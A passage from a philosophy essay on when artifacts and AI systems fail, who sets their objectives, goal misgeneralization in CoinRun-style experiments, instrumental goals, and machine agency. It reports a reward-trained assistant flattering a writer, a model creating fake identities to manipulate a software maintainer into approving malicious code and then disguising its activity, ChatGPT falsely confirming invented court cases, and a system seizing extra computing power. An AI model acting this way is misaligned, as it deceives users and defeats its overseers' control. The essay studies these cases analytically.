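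Floridi and colleagues do allow that software can fail in a looser sense, which they call misfunction. An artifact misfunctions when it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever the user types in English, switches to a language written from right to left, and indents the text. If a rival word processor handles the same steps without restarting, we have grounds for saying that Word misfunctions. But they attribute even this failure to errors of design or specification.

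Floridi and colleagues are convincing about where the mistake was made, but less so about whether the software performed badly. A multiplication program that returns 7 for 3 and 4 fails to do what it was bought for. They would say that we should criticise the design and judge each copy against it. By that standard, though, no copy could perform badly, however useless it was. It is more natural to say that the program performs badly because the programmer made a mistake.

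de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument for a different reason. They say it presupposes that engineers have complete control over what a machine does, and that software is a self-contained unit through which they exercise that control. They reply that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. Creating and running it also involves the activities of many people, so its performance can vary without a hardware failure or a design error. Better ways of proving programs correct could weaken the point about complexity, but not the point about the number of people involved. A pump's program may rely on code that strangers maintain and on an operating system that the hospital updated last week. Each part might meet its own specification and the combination still fail. In Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a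 short notice about their paper, they add that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed or who could have anticipated it.

### Are a trained model's failures design failures?

Copies of a trained AI model, like copies of ordinary software, do not age. Two copies may differ by chance on a single question, but over thousands of questions they should be equally reliable. If a model often gives wrong answers, the cause is therefore unlikely to be a defect in one copy. On the view that software failures are design errors, we should look for a mistake by the company that trained it.

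The company may well have made a mistake, such as training the model on pages full of wrong sums or releasing it without testing its arithmetic. But there need not be a mistake like the programmer's mistyped plus sign. Engineers write the training program, choose the data and decide what the training should reward. They do not write the rules by which the finished model multiplies, so if it gets 347 times 86 wrong, nobody can find a line where an engineer typed the wrong symbol.

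Suppose the company did everything a careful company could have done, and the model still gets two answers in a hundred wrong. Those failures are due to how the company made the model, but it doesn't follow that the company made an error, because an error requires someone to fall short of a standard. We can still say that the model answered badly, just as we can say that a pump's sensor drifted even if nobody could have built a better one.

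Floridi and colleagues propose judging whether a harmful side effect is a misfunction by comparing the device with similar ones. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions, because other ovens cook without damaging the floor. A petrol car that pollutes the air does not, unless people can get a comparable clean vehicle without extraordinary effort. The same test can be applied to an AI coding assistant that repairs a fault in a program but deletes an unrelated file. If comparable assistants make the same repair without deleting anything, this one misfunctions. If they all delete files occasionally, the deletions are more like exhaust fumes, a known drawback that users put up with.

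Oddly, this test allows a device to start counting as misfunctioning when nothing about it has changed. Floridi and colleagues expect that people will come to regard pollution as a misfunction of cars as clean vehicles become widely available at similar cost. An AI model could likewise start to count as misfunctioning on the day a rival company released a better one. That seems acceptable when judging whether the model is good enough to use, but it would be unfair to judge engineers that way if they finished their work before anyone knew how to do better.

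The objection from de Haas and Houkes applies even more clearly to AI products than to ordinary programs. A pharmacy's chatbot may combine one company's model with another's search tool and the pharmacy's own instructions. If the chatbot gives a wrong dose, the model may have misread a correct web page, or the search tool may have supplied a page about a different drug. A pharmacist who tells customers that "the AI got it wrong" has not identified whose performance failed.

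### Is "a bad pump" a remark about the pump?

So far it has seemed obvious that a pump with a drifted sensor performs badly. Franssen gives an analysis on which that judgement is really about the reasons of people who might use the pump. He writes "K" for a kind of artifact and "K-ing" for what people use it to do, so if K is a drill, K-ing is drilling. His definitions can be put like this:

- "x is a good K" means that x has certain features, and because of them a person who wants the result of K-ing has a reason to use x for it. The circumstances must suit the use plan, and the person must know the plan and be able to follow it.
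- "x is a malfunctioning K" means that x has certain features, and because of them a person has a reason not to use x for K-ing.

On this account, "the pump is faulty" works like a warning to nurses. The pump has not broken a rule, because rules and reasons apply only to people.

The analysis is attractive partly because it explains why the same object can be good for one user and bad for another. Sawing gypsum blocks ruins a saw, so do-it-yourself advice is to use a cheap or worn one, which makes the worn saw the good one for that job. Someone who could afford a new saw every day would disagree. Franssen also describes a computer with a virus, which malfunctions for someone who knows only how to run the installed software but works as reliably as ever for someone who knows how to remove the virus.

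The definition of malfunction needs some revision. Floridi and colleagues object that pollution gives people a reason not to use a car, yet a car that pollutes is not malfunctioning. Requiring a decisive reason not to use the device would exclude too much, since a car with a horrible squeal is malfunctioning even if its owner has good reason to keep driving it. Franssen himself rejects this stronger requirement, because a bank robber may still have a reason to bring a jammed gun if waving it about may be enough.

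Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, defends the opposite view, that some norms apply to artifacts themselves. He argues against Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy, two philosophers who explain all norms in terms of people's reasons. Franssen takes his general account of norms from Dancy, so Vaesen's argument also bears on Franssen's analysis.

Vaesen first shows that saying what an artifact ought to do is different from predicting what it will do. A pen ought to fall when I drop it, but I wouldn't call it a bad pen if it floated, whereas I would if it released no ink when I wrote. The two kinds of "ought" can conflict. A driver who left her headlights on and finds them glowing dimly expects the car not to start, but she can still say that it ought to start, because starting is part of what a car is for.

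He then argues that we can't always translate criticism of an artifact into criticism of its designer. A very old car that won't start is a poor means of transport, but its manufacturer did nothing wrong, since nobody knows how to build a car that lasts forever. This is a good reply to the view that every fault in a device is somebody's mistake. It works less well against Franssen, who explains a malfunction by users' reasons rather than designers' duties, because the owner of the old car has an excellent reason not to rely on it.

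The dispute is partly about what norms are. Vaesen admits that his arguments may not be decisive, and he defends norms for artifacts mainly because they help us make sense of engineering. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, goes further, arguing that these norms are part of reality and not only of our concepts. But we can decide whether the overdose was the pump's doing without settling this. If the sensor drifted, that fact about the pump gives a nurse a reason not to use it, a reason she wouldn't have if her colleague had mistyped. So even on Franssen's analysis, we can trace a failure to the device, though we can't accuse it of neglecting a duty.

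### Do calculators add?

Fred Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, objected more radically that some devices do not even do the things we credit them with. He distinguishes the actions that agents perform with instruments from the operations that instruments perform themselves. On his view, we do the adding when we use a calculator. The calculator only manipulates electrical impulses, to which people have assigned numerical meanings. He holds that symbols carry real information only if they are relevant to whatever is manipulating them, and numbers are not relevant to a calculator.

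This objection matters a great deal for calculators and language models, whose outputs are symbols. If Dretske is right, a correct sum is the work of the person who pressed the keys, and the calculator contributed only as a saw contributes to making a table. The objection does not apply to everything a machine does. An infusion pump pushes fluid into a vein whether or not anybody assigns a meaning to the fluid.

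Even then, the calculator would have some performance of its own. Suppose that a faulty chip makes it display 12 when a user enters 7 plus 4. The user pressed the right keys, and something in the calculator went wrong. Dretske can say that the instrument's operation failed, just as a saw can be blunt even though the carpenter makes the table. He would add that 12 is wrong only because people use those digits to stand for numbers.

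Vaesen also discusses an adding machine, an example he takes from Philip Pettit. To count as an adder, the machine ought to produce 11 when someone enters 7 and 4. This sets a standard for the machine's output without implying that it knows anything about numbers. *Interpretational Semantics* gives an even simpler account, on which to add is to be described by the plus function. Calculators clearly add in that sense, but perhaps so does a bucket when somebody pours in two litres of water and then three. Vaesen's condition helps to exclude the bucket, since people don't ordinarily treat a bucket as an adder or regard spilled water as a mistake in its addition.

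In Hauser and Rapaport's *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005), Larry Hauser makes the bolder claim that his pocket calculator, Cal, thinks, because it really calculates and calculating is a kind of thinking. He quotes Dretske's *Machines and the mental* (1985), which explains the meaning of symbols by their causal links to what they stand for. A person's word "dog" is about dogs partly because the sight and sound of dogs can prompt it, whereas a computer that merely stores the sentence "dogs are animals" has no such connection with dogs.

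Hauser replies that this requirement would make some people's words meaningless too. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, wrote books full of words for things she could neither see nor hear. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, because nobody can see or hear a number. Even if a symbol means two only when its user can apply it to pairs of things, a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her own breaths, and Cal can count key presses.

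The reply about key presses shows that Cal's symbols can be causally connected to things Cal counts, but not that the count has any relevance for Cal, which is what Dretske asked for in 1986. Rapaport, commenting on the essay, suggests that calculators think in a weak and unexciting sense but not in a stronger one. We can treat adding the same way. A calculator adds in the sense that its workings reliably produce sums, and that is enough for us to credit it with a correct answer or trace a wrong one to it. This leaves open whether it adds in the sense that a child does.

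Language models make it harder to say that people supplied all the meaning. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) observes that an account of a calculator's circuits tells us all we want to know about it, so we lose little by denying that it says anything. But advanced AI systems behave in complicated ways that a description of their smallest parts does not help us understand. The book looks for ways in which some claims about what AI systems mean could be literally true, though it does not claim to refute sceptics.

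Addition is an example. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that language models add by a trigonometric method. Calculator designers decide in advance which electrical states will stand for which numbers. Nobody decided this for the states inside a language model, and researchers had to study a finished model to find out how it adds. People did give the digits on the screen their meaning, so Dretske's point still holds for those. His demand that the symbols matter to the system is also still unmet, because a wrong sum matters no more to a finished model than to a calculator. Wrong answers led to changes in the model's weights during training, but that alone does not give the model a stake in getting the answer right.

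## Who decides what counts as success for an artifact?

A calculator's answer is wrong only if the calculator is supposed to add, and a jammed thermometer is bad only if someone wants to know the temperature. Philosophers have looked for what an artifact is supposed to do in the designer's intention, the user's purpose, the history of its kind, and its own organisation.

### Designers and users

One possible answer is the designer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Karen Neander thinks a designer gives an artifact its function as soon as she chooses it for an effect she believes or hopes it will have. This explains how a new kind of machine can fail. Suppose an inventor builds the first machine for folding fitted sheets, and it tears every sheet. No such machine has ever folded a sheet, but this one has still failed, because she built it to fold them.

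The designer's intention is less helpful for judging success once people put a thing to a new use. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of someone who anchors a boat with a large mainframe computer. If the boat drifts off, dragging the computer along the seabed, the computer is a bad anchor, and it doesn't matter that its engineers meant it to process payrolls.

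If any user's purpose can set the standard for success, almost anything can become a failure. Neander thinks users can give artifacts functions too, as when a woman hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe. But if the heel snaps off, she can't return the shoe as faulty, because shoes aren't supposed to drive nails.

There are also some functions that a single user can't create. The philosopher John Searle observes that things as different as gold ingots and bitcoin can serve as money because people collectively accept them as money. A shopper can't turn a beer mat into a banknote just by intending it to be one, so the mat doesn't fail as money when the cashier refuses it.

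### Why such things exist

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defines function by history instead. Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it was copied from earlier things that did something and exists partly because they did it. Factories make can openers because earlier can openers opened cans, so opening cans is the proper function of each new one. This is true even of a defective one that can't open a can.

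Millikan uses the defective can opener to argue against Robert Cummins, who explains a thing's function by the part it plays in a larger system. On Cummins's account, something functions as a pump only if it can pump, so a diseased heart that can't pump would lack the function it fails to perform. His account also seems to give clouds the function of producing rain, since they do that in the water cycle. Millikan agrees that clouds function as rain producers but denies that they are *for* anything, so a cloud that produces no rain has not malfunctioned.

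Beth Preston accepts both ideas. A plate has the proper function of holding food, and it has what she calls a system function when somebody puts it under a potted plant to catch the water. In the shoe example, driving nails was only a system function of the heel, so the heel did not malfunction when it broke.

The machine for folding sheets is awkward for a historical theory because it has no ancestors. Millikan covers such cases with *derived* proper functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before, but the new shade still has the function of camouflage because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the background. Similarly, Millikan holds that human intentions have the function of bringing about what people intend, so the machine gets a function from its inventor's intention.

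Preston leaves derived functions out of her theory. She argues that intentions are products of a culture, since only people who live among plates and potted plants can intend to put a plate under a potted plant. She may well be right about where intentions come from, but without derived functions it is hard for her to explain how the first machine for folding sheets could fail at anything. She has similar trouble with fertility talismans, which people make to ensure fertility. No talisman has ever ensured it, so past success can't explain why new ones exist. Yet it seems natural to say that talismans are for fertility and don't work.

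Millikan's theory has an odd result, which she accepts. Suppose molecules came together by cosmic accident to form an exact double of you. The double's heart would pump blood as well as yours does, but pumping would not be its function, because it was not copied from anything. Millikan compares people who disagree with those who take fool's gold for gold. She is offering a theory of what functions are, as a chemist does for gold, not a description of how people use the word. That is a reasonable defence of a scientific definition, but it is less convincing for everyday judgements of success and failure. If the double's heart stopped, a doctor would surely say it had failed.

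In *Internal perspectivalism*, Winning (2020) raises the more general problem that we can describe the same history in many ways. Suppose a population of mice evolves especially good hearing in one band of frequencies because the local hawks make a noise in that band. Then a mutation makes some hawks almost silent. When a mouse doesn't hear one coming, its hearing is malfunctioning if natural selection favoured the mouse's ears for detecting hawks, but not if it favoured them for detecting noises in that band. Both descriptions fit the history, and we tend to choose the one that gives the verdict we already wanted.

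### Standards that a system enforces on itself

Winning therefore looks for the standard inside the system. He imagines an automated factory in which some robots do the work and others patrol the floor. When a patrol robot detects a worker robot that isn't doing its job, it sends the worker for repair or scrap. The patrol robots react to certain differences in performance and ignore the rest. Winning thinks this determines what counts as proper functioning for the workers, and would do so even if the robots had come together by chance.

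His theory is mainly about living things, and it works best for cells. Proteins need to fold into the right shape, and sensor proteins detect when too many haven't. The cell may then slow protein production, make more of the molecules that help with folding, or in severe cases destroy itself. This response marks an unfolded protein as a failure, so we don't need to choose a description of the cell's history to know that it is one.

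The heart is a harder case because no single mechanism detects and corrects poor pumping. Winning replies that many small checks inside its cells add up to a standard for the whole organ, though he admits that nobody can yet trace them in detail. It isn't obvious that this standard would be pumping blood, since a heart with a badly shaped valve could consist entirely of cells that pass their own checks.

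A thermostat corrects the room's temperature and never its own performance, so it does not enforce a standard on itself. Winning says in a footnote that such simple feedback is not enough for a norm, because people have to decide how far the temperature must be from the setting to count as a malfunction. The standard for a thermostat must therefore come from people who want a warm room.

Even when a machine enforces its own standard, its owner may reject that standard. Suppose the patrol robots started scrapping every worker robot that fitted car doors correctly. By the factory's internal standard, fitting a door correctly would count as a malfunction. Winning accepts that an outsider might not think this standard is best for the factory, but the owner would go further and say that the patrol robots had gone wrong. Her complaint seems stronger than an outsider's opinion because she had the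 factory built to make cars.

### The vending machine that went to Panama

Dennett's 1987 example of the "two-bitser" shows how completely an artifact's objective can depend on people. The two-bitser is the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine ("two bits" is slang for 25 cents). When someone puts in a quarter, the tester goes into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. It sometimes goes into Q for a slug, a worthless piece of metal that resembles a quarter, and it sometimes rejects a real quarter. Dennett argues that these count as mistakes because the people who design, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters. A good slug sets off the tester just as reliably as a quarter does, so without those people's intentions we could equally call it a detector of quarters and slugs that works correctly when it accepts either.

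Now somebody ships the tester to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 look different from US quarters, but American mints struck them from the same stock, and standard vending machines can't tell them apart. Going into Q for a quarter-balboa would be a mistake in the United States. Although nothing inside the tester has changed, that response is correct in a Panamanian drinks machine, where a US quarter counts as a slug.

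Dennett asks whether the tester gets its first coin right after the move to Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the tester for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then it identifies the first one correctly, even if nobody has reset its counter after years of use in the United States. If the tester arrived by mistake, its first response means nothing, though people may soon notice that it is useful and adopt it. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what the tester was really detecting.

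Most of his opponents would agree about the tester. Intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something, as a belief or an aim is. His opponents hold, with Searle, that artifacts have only *derived* intentionality, which they get from the people who make and use them, while minds have *original* intentionality, which they get from nobody. Suppose somebody takes Jones to a planet of "schmorses", animals that only trained biologists can distinguish from horses, and he sees one. Searle's side would say there is a fact about whether Jones thinks he is looking at a horse, however hard it may be to discover, whereas the corresponding question about the vending machine is up to an interpreter.

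Dennett tries to undermine this contrast with another story. You want to see the 25th century, so you have yourself put to sleep until 2401 inside a robot you designed to protect you. You can't supervise it, so it must find its own energy, avoid danger and bargain with other people's robots. It will form plans you never thought of, and some may work against you. Anyone who thinks artifacts have only derived aims must say that all the robot's aims derive from yours. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe human beings as survival machines for their genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's aims are derived because it exists to protect you, then ours are derived too, from natural selection.

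The obvious reply is that natural selection has no mind. The robot could inherit your intentions, but our genes had none to pass on, so perhaps our aims begin with us. Dennett accepts this difference but thinks it supports his view. The chain of derivation has to end somewhere, and he thinks it can end in a process that shapes things for reasons without representing those reasons. He also objects that Searle's view depends on our being able to tell by introspection what we mean.

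I would separate the question of where an aim came from from the question of whose it is, because someone who took up the piano only to please her parents may come to love playing for its own sake. Dennett similarly says that people can learn to ignore what evolution built them for and choose their own highest good. If so, being made for a purpose does not by itself stop a robot from having its own aims. The robot would still have to be able to care about something, and Dennett's story doesn't show that it can.

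In correspondence with Dennett, Dretske allowed as a compromise that an artifact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it could not have it when it was first made. Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between the learning period, when an inner state is still getting its meaning, and the time after that, when the system can make mistakes. He asked whether anything marks that line. For many AI models something like it does exist, because the company stops changing the weights and releases the model. But the company also chose what the model would learn from, so the model's learning is less independent of human purposes than an animal's.

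### How an AI system gets its objective

Developers set the objective of a trained system in stages. They begin with something they want. Training needs a score, so they write a reward, which is a rule for scoring behaviour. Training then adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scores well, but the resulting dispositions may not match what the developers wanted. Finally, a user asks the trained system for something.

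Suppose a company wants an assistant that gives writers honest comments. Honesty is hard to score, so the company rewards comments that writers rate highly. Writers like praise, so the assistant learns to praise them. A novelist then asks whether her manuscript is ready to send to publishers. It is not ready, but the assistant tells her it is, and she gives the reply five stars. The reply succeeds by the measure the company rewarded and fits the habit the assistant learned, but it is not what the company wanted or what the novelist asked for.

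*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) reviews research on how a written reward can differ from what developers want. The reward may give the right qualities the wrong weights, as when friendliness counts for more than accuracy. It may measure a substitute for what matters, such as ratings instead of honesty. Or it may measure the right thing too narrowly, for example by testing comments only on short stories.

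There may also be more than four objectives. Fourie points out that an institution's objectives can differ from those of training, and that a user's actual intentions can differ from both. For example, the company may need the novelist to renew her subscription, and the novelist may secretly want encouragement more than the honest opinion she requested.

The user's request matters more for some systems than for others. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) classifies AI systems by the technical capability that people design them to provide, such as predicting an individual's credit risk. For a credit-scoring system, that capability largely sets the standard for success. An assistant that will try almost any task has no such standard until a user gives it one.

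### The agent that ran past the coin

Training can teach an agent the wrong objective even when the written reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a program that chooses a character's moves, to play the simple video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The researchers rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which lay at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

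They call this goal misgeneralization: a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that kept running into enemies on the new levels would instead have shown a loss of ability. In training, an agent pursuing the coin and one heading for the right-hand end would have made much the same moves and earned the same reward. The reward therefore didn't favor either goal, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

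The agent did much better when the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and found that the agent could handle coins placed anywhere.

Counting coins alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In Sosa's terms, most of the standard agent's successes were probably accurate without being apt, because the coin happened to be in its way. An agent trained by another method gave far better evidence that it was after coins when it turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

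Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out mathematically when this can happen. In their example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. Call a maze "revealing" if a mouse that heads for the corner can do much worse there than one that heads for the cheese. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the theory uses four quantities:

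- α is the share of training mazes that are revealing.
- ε is how far below the best possible average score training may stop.
- β is the share of revealing mazes that the mouse meets after training.
- C is the minimum loss that the wrong goal can cause in a revealing maze.

They prove that if α is no greater than ε, some policy (a rule for choosing moves) pursues the corner perfectly and still passes as nearly optimal in training, but afterward falls short of the best possible score by more than β times C. Suppose one training maze in a thousand is revealing and training stops within 0.01 of the best score. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so it may still pass as nearly optimal. If nine mazes in ten are revealing after training, and pursuing the wrong goal lowers the score by at least 0.5 in each, the mouse will lose more than 0.45 on average. The theorem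 shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

Their remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the mazes where the mouse has the most "regret", the gap between its score and the best possible one. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy within ε of the best by this method stays within ε of the best score on any mix of the same mazes. In experiments on simple grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, but they still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

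The proof assumes that the written reward is right even in rare cases. If it is, the method can bring what training instils closer to that reward. But the method can't correct a reward that differs from what developers want. For example, an adversary could search for the novels on which an assistant's comments got the worst ratings, and the assistant would learn to please the writers of those novels too.

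### Which objective did the agent fail by?

When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it fails by the researchers' intentions and by the reward they wrote, but succeeds by the objective it seems to have learned. Millikan's theory, which she applies to learned behaviour, supports the researchers' verdict because of the agent's training history. The agent has a habit of running right because doing so used to lead to coins, and reaching the wall would have earned nothing if the coin had not been there. On her theory, the habit therefore has the function of getting coins, and it fails when the agent runs past one.

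The answer is less clear on Winning's theory. During training, the reward process worked rather like the patrol robots, since it sorted performances and changed the agent accordingly. But that process stops when training ends, and apparently nothing inside the finished agent treats a missed coin as an error. On this view, the agent may no longer have a standard of its own that it could fail to meet.

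A new user could also change what counts as success for the agent, as the Pepsi-Cola franchise holder did for the coin tester. A game designer who wants to know whether each of her levels can be crossed might find the agent ideal. It would make the same moves as before, but running past coins would no longer be a failure.

For this reason, "the agent failed to collect the coin" is better than "the agent failed". People assessing the training should judge it by what the developers wanted, because the training was meant to achieve that. A user with a complaint can usually appeal to what she asked for, provided the developers offered the system for that kind of task. The learned objective is useful for predicting what the system will do next, but it is a poor standard for judging the system, because the writing assistant would count as doing very well by it.

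Even when people agree on an objective that ranks performances, they still have to decide how bad a performance must be to count as failure. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to get a low reward in the new conditions, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low". The paper makes a similar point about rewards that a system can exploit. One can prove that a written reward sometimes favours the worse of two policies without learning whether the policy that results from training is harmful, let alone catastrophic.

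### Is a learned objective the system's own?

The researchers didn't want or ask for an agent that ran to the right, and they didn't build it or reward it for that, so its objective is not derived in the way that the coin tester's is. But it would be strange to conclude that the agent has original aims, as a person does on Searle's view. Searle could say that it has no aim and only behaves as if it had one.

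Exactly what the agent learned is also uncertain. It might have been heading for the tall wall that it would have met at the end of every training level. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right" over "move to the wall". They also found that the part of the agent that chose moves had learned a direction as its stand-in for the coin, whereas the part that estimated future reward had learned a place. If "the agent's objective" means a single aim shared by the whole system, this agent may not have one.

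In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. One could say that it had been looking for yellow things all along, or that it had no settled objective until it faced the choice. As with Dennett's coin tester, there may be no fact that settles which description is right.

The researchers compare such agents with human beings. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but most people care more about food or love than about having as many children as possible. We don't think a woman with no children and many friends has malfunctioned, and we regard her love for her friends as her own. But she can also notice that evolution favoured something else and decide she doesn't mind. Nothing in the CoinRun experiments suggests that the agent could compare running right with collecting coins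 and prefer one.

The objective is the agent's own in the limited sense that matters for attributability, because running past the coin came from a stable disposition in the agent that no designer or user put there on purpose. That doesn't make the agent blameworthy, and it doesn't excuse the developers if they could have foreseen the result and varied the levels.

### Goals that follow from other goals

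Some objectives that nobody specified help a system achieve the ones it was given. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and they worry most about systems that acquire resources, gain power or avoid being switched off. Fourie uses Aristotle to argue that such goals are not malfunctions.

Aristotle thought that natural things contain the source of their own characteristic changes, and artifacts do not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. People give it its purpose as a bed, but that purpose makes some features necessary, since nobody can sleep on a bed that is unstable or steeply sloped. Aristotle calls this hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, for example, there must be bricks and beams.

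Fourie applies the idea to AI systems, whose ends come from training and use. If training rewards long-term planning and the system works where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to reach its end, although no designer told it to. Other instrumental goals may arise by accident when independent causes meet. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals, for instance by limiting how far ahead a system plans, rather than expect to remove them like software bugs.

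Fourie is right that a system can acquire resources without anything in it being broken, but it may still have failed. If its developers also wanted it to stay within its permissions, a system that seizes extra computing power fails by that objective, even if the power helps it do its task. Fourie himself says that developers need not accept harmful behaviour.

"Necessary" is also often too strong. Controlling its user's bank account might be convenient for an assistant booking a train ticket, but it can buy the ticket without that. Where a resource is only convenient, developers may be able to train a system to do without it, so some instrumental goals could be easier to remove than Fourie suggests.

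A system may also keep pursuing a means it no longer needs. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze of keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Hypothetical necessity explains why the agent collected keys in training, but not why it kept collecting them once it had enough.

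## When does a system act, and not merely operate?

Programmers call the program that ran past the coin an agent, but in computing the word means little more than a program that carries out tasks by itself. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, point out that philosophers use "agency" differently, to mean the capacity to act, which they usually connect with intentions.

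A woman who comes home to a cold house and switches on the heating is acting, but if a thermostat switches it on, most people would say only that the device has worked. The aim and the result are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in how the heating comes to be switched on.

### Beliefs and desires

On the standard theory, an action is behaviour that beliefs and desires cause in the right way. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Roughly, a person acts intentionally when three conditions hold:

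- She wants some result, or favours it in some other way.
- She believes that behaving in this way will help to bring it about.
- The desire and the belief together cause the behaviour, in the right way.

Davidson explained the words "in the right way" with a story about a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that letting go would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and also caused his grip to loosen, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about what the right way is. Sosa's theory has a similar gap, since he gives no formula for when a success manifests a competence.

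In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) reports a definition of agency by the philosopher Christian List that machines could meet. List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to interact with its surroundings on the basis of both. A thermostat may meet these conditions. Its sensor registers 17 degrees, its dial is set to 20, and the two together switch on the boiler.

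To avoid counting a thermostat as something that acts, we have to say more about beliefs and desires. A person who believes that the room is cold might put on a jumper, warn a guest or go to the pub. The thermostat's reading of 17 degrees can only switch on the boiler, so it seems too limited to be a belief. This objection is weaker for more flexible machines. When an AI system finds that a file is missing, it may search for the file, write a new one or tell the user. People who deny that such a system has beliefs usually think that belief requires more than flexible use, such as consciousness.

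### The intentional stance

Dennett asked when it is useful to describe a system as having beliefs and desires. We can predict what a thing will do from physics, or from its design if we assume that it works properly. We can also take what he called the intentional stance, where we work out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett did not look for a further fact that would make the beliefs genuine.

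We can take this stance towards a thermostat, but we gain almost nothing, because we can already predict what it will do from its design. The stance is much more useful for a chess program. Nobody can follow the program's calculations, but a good player can often guess its next move by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen.

The stance is also useful for recent AI systems. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on cyber-security tests of Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model. In Fourie's summary, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. These steps make sense together if we suppose the model was trying to get the code approved and expected honesty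 to fail.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, objects that the stance can fail to predict what AI systems do. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked the system whether the cases were real, and it had assured them they were. The lawyers assumed that a system that knew the law would not make up cases. But they may have attributed the wrong desire to it. Someone who assumed that ChatGPT was trying to give a confident and welcome answer would have predicted its behaviour much better.

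### Agency without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid the question of mental states altogether. They propose three guidelines:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A plain thermostat is interactive, but it responds only when the temperature changes and always follows the same rule. Adding a timer that lowers the setting at night makes it autonomous in this sense, but not adaptable.

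Floridi and Sanders add that agency depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the features we choose to describe the system by. Suppose a chess computer adjusts its strategy after every defeat. An opponent who sees only its moves would say that it changes its own rules. An engineer who reads the code might say that it has one fixed rule for updating some numbers. By these guidelines, the computer is adaptable on the first description but not the second. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks there must be a single answer.

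The guidelines also leave out goals. Goals are central to "minimal agency", a theory that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), based on the organisation of living things. They give three conditions, which they regard as individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the boundary.
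- Interactional asymmetry: the system is at times an active source of its exchanges with its surroundings.
- Normativity: it regulates those exchanges by a goal or norm that comes from its own organisation.

They test the conditions on cases that fail at least one. Gas in a container has no individuality, because the container holds it together. A cell undergoing osmosis is an individual and may benefit from the process, but it is not the source of it. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her own tremors, but the tremors follow no norm of hers. A kitten warmed by its mother has a norm, because it must stay within a certain temperature range, but the mother is the active one. A bacterium that swims towards its food meets all three conditions, so the theory counts it as an agent.

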